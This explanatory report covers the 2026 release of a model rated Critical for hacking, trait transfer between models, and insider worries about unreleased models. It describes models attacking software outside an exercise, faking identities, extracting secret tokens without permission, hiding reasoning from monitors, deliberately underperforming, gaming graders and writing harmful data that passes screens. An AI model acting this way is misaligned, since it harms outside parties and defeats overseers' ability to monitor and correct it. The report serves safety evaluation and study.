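- Has the wording changed since the first statement? If "would have flagged" has become "would have prevented", the company should be able to point to the evidence that justifies the change.

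## GPT-6 Astra: a model rated "Critical" and then released

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after announcing that the model's hacking ability might have reached the Critical level. In those weeks the company paused some training, tightened its internal security and tested new safeguards. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, and the company published much of the evidence behind its decision to release it anyway.

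### What the Critical threshold means

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks of every severity level that exploit them. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

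These definitions contain no numbers, so OpenAI had to judge what counts as "many" systems and how well protected they must be. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to attack known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. But OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public too recently to be in the training data. Astra succeeded in 31.5% of cases, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it found during the test.

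The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

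Irregular, an outside security company, found a similar improvement but a clearer limit. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. However, there were only seven Elite challenges, and a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

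The Critical rating therefore depends heavily on a few successes in OpenAI's own laboratory. One could reasonably argue that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. But when a company is deciding how much protection a model needs, rating it too high is safer than rating it too low.

### The pause

OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion on the night of August 6 and announced it the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's agentic training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

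OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to strengthen its training systems after the Hugging Face incident. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, reported that the company's largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, along with a "significant number" of other Astra workloads. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the longest delay affected those versions more than the one it was about to release.

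The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's restrictions were narrower, since work that met the new requirements continued. OpenAI arguably still complied, because it had not yet rated Astra Critical. But Astra probably had much of this ability before OpenAI finished assessing it. A rule that takes effect only with the final rating does not cover the assessment period, and OpenAI partly filled that gap by acting on a suspicion.

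On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, it released the model first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme for security work. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Two ways the model could do harm

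OpenAI's safeguards had to cover two risks. One was that people would use Astra to attack others. The company's worst scenarios include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

The other risk is that Astra does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as breaking into another company's systems to finish a task. The Hugging Face incident showed that this can happen before release.

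OpenAI therefore applied some protections during development. It encrypted Astra's checkpoints, limited who could use them and isolated the model's test environments more strictly. A monitor checks everything Astra does with tools inside the company and can alert staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, which amount to a second gate. Anthropic's one-day check on Mythos Preview had a similar purpose. OpenAI hasn't said what score a model needs to pass its tests. Once a model passes, access stays restricted for a period before staff can use it widely as a coding agent.

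### Resistance to misuse

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers that help protect its products. Other AI models had written the prompts to get past earlier OpenAI models, which put Sol at a disadvantage, so the gap may overstate how much better Astra would do against other attacks. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned one attacker's methods.

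Refusals alone would not be enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would probably get through at least once:

> 1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and may reuse a method that cannot work. But repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice the attacker. Its classifiers can block an answer that Astra should have refused, and Astra applies stricter refusals to accounts that look risky.

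Four private companies tried to break these combined safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Unlike ordinary attackers, those searches had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules.

Axios reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

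### Evidence about unauthorised action

OpenAI regards Astra's own behaviour as the main protection against unauthorised action. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in several new tests. The first four rows of the table cover tests run without the products' outer safeguards, and the last two cover tests that used standard product instructions.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
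| Attacks on a honeypot during very hard hacking tasks | 56% | None |
| Attempts to get around a refusal by auto-review | 5% | None |
| Attempts to get around a warning or an access restriction at work | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions from a message board | 52% | None |
| Unintended harm in simulated office tasks | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

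Astra did better in every row. It could not have trained on the tests with auto-review and warnings, because OpenAI built those tests after Astra's training ended. But some of the remaining failures resemble the early steps of the Hugging Face attack. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking permission, Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

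OpenAI added a monitor to the public product as a second layer. It reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation if it detects severe misbehaviour. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, some harm may happen before it reacts. For certain API requests, it can send an alert but cannot pause the agent automatically.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a more worrying result in a test based on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra tried to plant malicious code in software outside the exercise, created fake identities to deceive the software's developers, or made useful contributions first to win their trust. No real project was at risk.

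Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it more explicitly. Clear instructions helped, but customers can't be expected to anticipate every action they need to forbid. AISI later reported that Astra made such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model may still be right on average, but it doesn't hold for every kind of task.

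### What "no attempts" can prove

Astra's true attack rate could still be above zero despite the clean results in the table. If n independent trials produce no attacks, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, by the calculation used earlier for OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. That bound is about 1% after 300 clean trials and about 0.1% after 3,000.

OpenAI doesn't state how many honeypot trials it ran, but its percentages imply a minimum for Sol. In a rerun later in September, Sol solved the assigned problem legitimately in 0.3% of trials. A single success in fewer than 286 trials would round to 0.4% or more, so Sol must have had at least 286 trials. If Astra had the same number of trials as Sol, the upper bound on its rate is about 1%, or lower if they had more than 286.

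That would still be a large improvement on Sol's 56%. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test that led to the Hugging Face incident. Among 10,000 agents on similar tasks, a rate of 1% would mean 100 attacks.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. OpenAI chose the hardest problems and planted only two kinds of honeypot. If it ran the same problems many times, the 300 trials may contain much less information than 300 different situations would.

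An even bigger problem is that the bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, so the upper bound is 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, which is more than ten times that bound.

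The same applies to the honeypots. OpenAI saw no attacks on them, yet AISI saw Astra go out of bounds in 12% of runs in a different hacking exercise. In a September 9 update to the system card, OpenAI cautioned that a clean result in these tests did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

### When a model recognises a test

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work sessions. Apollo found signs of such awareness in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days to test Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

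Suppose a model recognises half of 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 150 are evidence of how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound doubles from 1% to 2%. If it recognises every trial, a clean result provides no such evidence.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour because of it. OpenAI repeated its comparison on only the coding tasks where neither model mentioned a possible test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can't rule out cases where a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

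Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. It may have attacked outside targets partly because it believed they weren't real. If so, the 12% would overstate the danger. AISI had not settled this when OpenAI published the results. But a model that attacks only what it believes is fake can still do real damage when it is mistaken. AISI pointed out that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

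### When written reasoning reveals less

Researchers often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, looking for signs that it recognizes a test or has bad motives. This works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and training can weaken that connection.

Astra's reasoning is less revealing than that of its predecessor, Sol. On coding tasks that were impossible as set, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a restriction. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would find a shortcut harder to spot when it is described Astra's way, although OpenAI does not take such wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

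Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning. When the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra followed instructions about its form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This ability grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, but it is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning itself. AISI also estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes without written reasoning, up from less than 4 minutes for Sol.

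To test what this could mean for monitoring, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning but not its actions. Astra wrote less, even though nobody had asked it to hide anything, and some of its successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the actions caught every attack.

Secret underperformance is harder to detect, because a deliberate wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch this behaviour reliably if a model tried it. There is no sign that Astra did this on its own, but the finding matters for the release gate because tests of dangerous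 abilities assume that the model is trying to do well.

These problems affect some of Astra's results more than others. The honeypot test counts actions, so an attack counts even if the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. In the simulated coding tasks, however, OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, so some of the fall from 73 serious flags to 34 could come from reasoning that reveals less. OpenAI could investigate this by judging both models on their actions alone.

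OpenAI released the model despite the decline because its other tests suggested Astra was better behaved than Sol. The company has promised not to let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate good behaviour, but has not said where the limit is.

### The AI Security Institute's test in December

On December 1, three months after Astra's release, AISI published stronger outside evidence about the model's hacking ability. The results came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had designed to be secure. Earlier exercises often contained a deliberate way in, but Zero Energy had no planned route for an attacker, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

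Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in all 12 runs. The original Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). AISI had expected the network to withstand attacks "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

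Twelve runs are enough to show that the newer model usually succeeds under these conditions. The reasoning behind the 3/n bound also applies to successes. If the true success rate is s, the chance of 12 successes in a row is s^12, which falls to 5% when s is about 78%, so the true rate is probably at least that high. For the original Astra, which succeeded in all 11 completed runs, the lower bound is 76%.

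The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and it cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which might have given an alert security team time to notice and respond. The head start probably doesn't explain the whole result, since Sol failed on the same network.

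OpenAI's September evidence for the Critical rating came mostly from individual programs rather than a whole protected network, and these results address that one weakness. But AISI had asked the models to attack, so the exercise measured their ability to do so, not how often they would attack unasked.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). An attacker using the public version would first have to get past its safeguards, which was not part of this test. The fastest run cost about $50 in computing, so anyone who got past the safeguards could afford to try many networks.

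## Experiments on how traits pass from one model to another

When OpenAI shut down the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it also shut down the prototype's derivative models. Withdrawing one model doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because whatever made it misbehave may also have affected other models. An unreleased model can be connected to a deployed one in at least four ways:

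- Both may start from the same base model and inherit its tendencies.
- The company may train both on the same tasks with the same graders, so that each learns the same bad habit separately.
- The company may distil the unreleased model into the product, or reuse text that the unreleased model wrote.
- The unreleased model may help to build the product by writing code, producing training data or judging the product's behaviour.

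An unreleased model can change the product only through distillation or internal work. A shared base model or grader can also give both models the same traits. In that case, the unreleased model's behaviour is a warning about the product, but deleting that model does not fix the product.

### A shared base model

According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, Anthropic thinks that misaligned behaviour in Claude came mainly from pre-training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, every model built on the same base would start with the same tendency. A direct test would be to pre-train a second Claude without that text, which would be extremely expensive.

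Post-training may not fully overwrite what a model learned in pre-training, the stage that typically uses most of the data and computing power. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models resist further training and drift back towards tendencies from pre-training.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic claims that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in its current ones. This argument relies on similarities between the models. By the same reasoning, bad behaviour by an unreleased model is also evidence about related models, as with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

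### Shared tasks and graders

In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs.

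Both copies then got a coding task. They had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but they could not finish the task without it. The table gives the share of runs in which they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

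By late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. The 87% was also close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents.

The pattern was similar in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. It also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices changed much less when the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, both effects should have grown.

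Training that leads to cheating seems to make this worse. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, on coding tasks where it learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. In a simple coding test, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

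The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and safety training might have reduced the effect. But released models are also sensitive to their graders. Højmark and colleagues point to METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with one of its standard harnesses. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easier to cheat on, increasingly so as training went on.

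No published experiment seems to have trained two separate models with the same graders to see whether both develop the same fault. They probably would, at least sometimes, because the same rewards would push both in the same direction. If so, a company has to repair the tasks and graders before reusing them, as OpenAI has begun to do with its new graders for impossible tasks.

### The owl experiment

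Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers, is a common way to make a cheaper model. If the teacher has a fault, an obvious precaution is to remove every trace of it from the answers before training the student on them.

Alex Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) that this precaution can fail. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that wasn't correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction about owls. They then asked the student for its favourite animal.

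*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 students trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60% of the time. Control students, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, did so 12% of the time. The researchers included the controls because fine-tuning on numbers might change a model's answers about animals regardless of the teacher's preference.

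Preferences also passed through code. Students picked up harmful behaviour from misaligned teachers through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had missed some meaningful references to the traits, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers couldn't tell better than chance which trait they came from. Shuffling the numbers across the teacher's answers also greatly reduced the effect, which is evidence against particular numbers acting as a code word for owls.

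The transfer largely failed when teacher and student started as different models.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this failure. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that a little training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On a given input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J describes how strongly each weight affects the output. Training the student to imitate the teacher on that input moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. Multiplying this by d shows whether the student is moving towards the teacher:

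> d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student in the opposite direction from the teacher. The step goes at least partly in the teacher's direction unless the two models already give the same output. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. Since d is the change that gave the teacher its trait, a student that moves in that direction picks up a little of the trait.

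The argument does not hold if the two models start from different weights. Their outputs then differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and the same weight may have a different function in each network.

The theorem covers a single small step, so it can't predict how strong a trait will be after thousands of them. It also assumes that training has changed the teacher's weights, whereas the owl teacher had ordinary weights and an extra instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examines that case and finds that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. The students picked up almost nothing when researchers removed that direction while the teacher was producing data, but they did pick up the trait when researchers added the direction without any instruction.

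### Later replications

The effect has been replicated, but unevenly. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced it with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and showed that it extends to preferences for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

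Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one setting, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training, but in 12.9% without them. A tester who uses different instructions from those used in training could therefore miss the trait.

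Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a very small model, Pythia-160M. Nief and colleagues had used a much larger model, so both results may be right. Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student have to start as the same model. In the table, a student counts as affected if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

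| Teacher and student | Share of students affected | Median increase among affected students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same initial weights but a different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different initial weights and pre-training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
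| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can pass between different models, but usually much more weakly. The same-model rows are the closest match for a prototype and a product built on the same base model. If the company pre-trained a new base for the product, the rows for different models are a better guide, although a few of those students still changed a lot. In the Pythia models with different initial weights and data order, the largest increase was 61 points.

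These figures come from students that trained on finished lists of numbers. In another common form of distillation, the student writes text and learns from the probability the teacher gives to each possible next word. When Tang and colleagues tried this, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and having the same starting model gave no consistent advantage. Part of this effect is easier to explain than the owl result, because the student could learn from the probability the teacher gave to the word "bear" even though the text didn't mention bears. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation in a related test, the effect fell sharply.

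Data can also contain a trait that a particular student doesn't pick up. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovered the teacher's hidden instruction from its output, even when students trained on that output barely changed. So if a company tries suspect data on one model and sees no effect, it can't assume that the data are safe for another.

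OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a distilled model unless its abilities may have increased significantly. This leaves a gap, because subliminal learning can change what a model tends to do without making it more capable.

### Internal models as builders and judges

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop new ones. AI's share of this work has grown quickly. The Next Web put Claude's share of the company's code at 80% in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder put it at over 90%.

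Research involves deciding what to try next as well as writing code. In an internal experiment, Claude's choice of the next step matched a human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) adds that the estimate is for August, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude models then investigated and rated how automated they were, so the estimate relies on the models'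 judgement of their own role.

These figures measure Claude's opportunity to influence its successors and are not evidence that it has harmed them. People directly check only a small part of what Claude does. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most urgent go to a human reviewer.

Internal models can also write training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated screen would catch harmful data. The researchers told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned. They let it practise against a screen similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production, and it succeeded given enough attempts.

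The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided, and the screen is only one of Anthropic's defences. Nobody deployed the resulting models. Claude was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do this unasked, but it shows that data can pass a screen like Anthropic's and still do harm. Together with the owl experiment, it suggests that inspecting the data is a weak safeguard on its own, since harmful data can get through whether or not anyone intended the harm.

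Companies also use models to judge other models, and a model with a fault could miss the same fault in a new one. GPT-5.6 Sol's lapses when it analysed the Hugging Face transcripts for METR were a version of this problem. In a more encouraging test, Treutlein and colleagues had a person and an automated auditor examine five models. They caught all three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and correctly judged the other two harmless. But with only three such models, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, by the calculation used for AISI's tests of Astra. The researchers also hadn't trained those three models to hide what they were doing.

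Internal models can also improve their successors. Anthropic had Claude run alignment training on other models and saw fewer failures afterwards, though it did not test whether the gains lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The company is more worried about a future in which AI systems develop their successors without people. The Decoder quotes its warning that rare faults could then build up over generations, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

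### What later training can change

A deployed model may well behave better than a related unreleased one, because post-training can reduce a bad tendency. But it is hard to tell whether the tendency is gone or has only stopped showing up in tests.

When Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its misalignment tests, the model did better on that test but no better on separate automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably worked better, and the improvement carried over to situations unlike those in the training data.

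Research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it misbehave much more widely, gives similar reasons for caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that existing remedies reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Some only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when something in the conversation triggers the old behaviour.

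It is also unclear how far the subliminal learning results apply to frontier products. Most of the replications used small models and simple preferences, and many trained the student on little except numbers the teacher generated. Frontier products are trained on much other data, which might drown out a weak signal. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4.1, a commercial model. Companies also distil models using ordinary text, which can convey more than numbers can. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered text.

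The evidence from products is much thinner than the evidence from experiments:

| Route | Seen in products | Shown in experiments | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | Anthropic attributes misaligned behaviour in Claude mainly to pre-training | Models can drift back towards tendencies from pre-training | That a given product shares a given prototype's fault |
| Shared tasks and graders | Some released models cheat or pay attention to their graders | o3 checkpoints sided more with the grader as training went on | That the same graders caused the same fault in two models |
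| Distillation | Companies use it widely, but there seems to be no public case of a hidden trait reaching a frontier product | Traits pass through filtered data, usually most strongly between copies of one model | That this has happened in a frontier product |
| Internal work | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and leads about a quarter of its AI research | Claude, when told to, wrote harmful data that passed a screen | That an internal model's faults have reached a product this way |

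A company could investigate distillation in its own products with the same kind of control as in the owl experiment. It would train one copy of the product's base model on data from the suspect model and another on similar data from a model without the fault, then compare how often each misbehaves. Both copies should go through the product's usual post-training before the comparison, because customers need to know what misbehavior remains after it.

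## The stronger models that had not been released in November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than the ones they were selling, and many of their employees doubted that the companies could release them safely. Mills (2026) reported this for Axios on November 24 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

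### What the sources told Axios

The sources worried mainly about control. They told Mills that the strongest models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Reinforcement learning had made the models better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. The most advanced ones had also hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

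Some of the insider sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market five days before the article came out.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson also pointed to the delay in pre-training a recent model. As Mills quotes them, neither company disputes that employees are worried or that the unreleased models are much stronger. This is weak confirmation at best, since companies often avoid discussing unreleased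 products.

Two dozen sources are good evidence that the worry exists and that people inside the companies are arguing about it. They can't establish how common the worry is among thousands of employees, because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Readers also can't check the technical claims, because Mills does not identify the models or describe the tests. "Impossible to contain" could mean one escape in a thousand runs or an escape in every run.

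Some of the account is consistent with on-the-record evidence. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's written reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. But OpenAI did not find that Astra was deliberately deceiving its monitors, so the claim about cover stories rests on the anonymous sources.

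### What the models had done in public view

The claim about ability is much easier to check. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. The positions of these points determine how the prime numbers are spread out.

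The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) dates the discovery to Sunday, November 15. Alpöge had been working with Claude for months and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Their work had produced more than 250,000 pages.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Volunteers confirmed within a day that it was correct, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. They used two independent tools to make sure that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the real Riemann hypothesis, then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

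The volunteers didn't need access to the model and didn't have to trust Anthropic. Nobody has a comparable way to check a claim that a model is controllable, because controllability depends on what the model would do in untested situations.

Ten days later, Anthropic published results on the mathematics behind some of the newest encryption standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that these also came from unreleased Claude models. Together with the proof, these results strongly support what Axios's sources said about the models' ability, but they are not evidence that the models are hard to control.

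### When customers might get similar abilities

The weights of Claude Fable 5.2 did not change when another version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Fable had the same abilities and faults on November 21 as on November 19. An unreleased model can influence later products through distillation or internal work, but Fable's customers would see a difference only if the company retrained or replaced it.

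The proof is more useful as a forecast of what customers will be able to buy next. A few dated cases give a rough idea of the delay:

- OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might have reached the Critical level. The full delay was longer, because the model existed before the announcement.
- Fable 5 came out 105 days after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, a model of the same class.
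- OpenAI's experimental Mathematical Olympiad model, from July 2025, still wasn't a product at least five months later.

If the model behind the Riemann proof followed the first two cases, the public would get something similar between mid-December 2026 and the end of February 2027, counting from November 15. Staff probably had the model before that date, which would move the forecast dates earlier. But Anthropic had paused general releases of its new advanced models, and a research version may never become a product. Early 2027 is a fair guess, but a much later date is quite possible.

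The delay also varies by ability. Fable 5 gave the public Mythos-class coding in June, but its classifiers were meant to keep Mythos-class hacking from most users.

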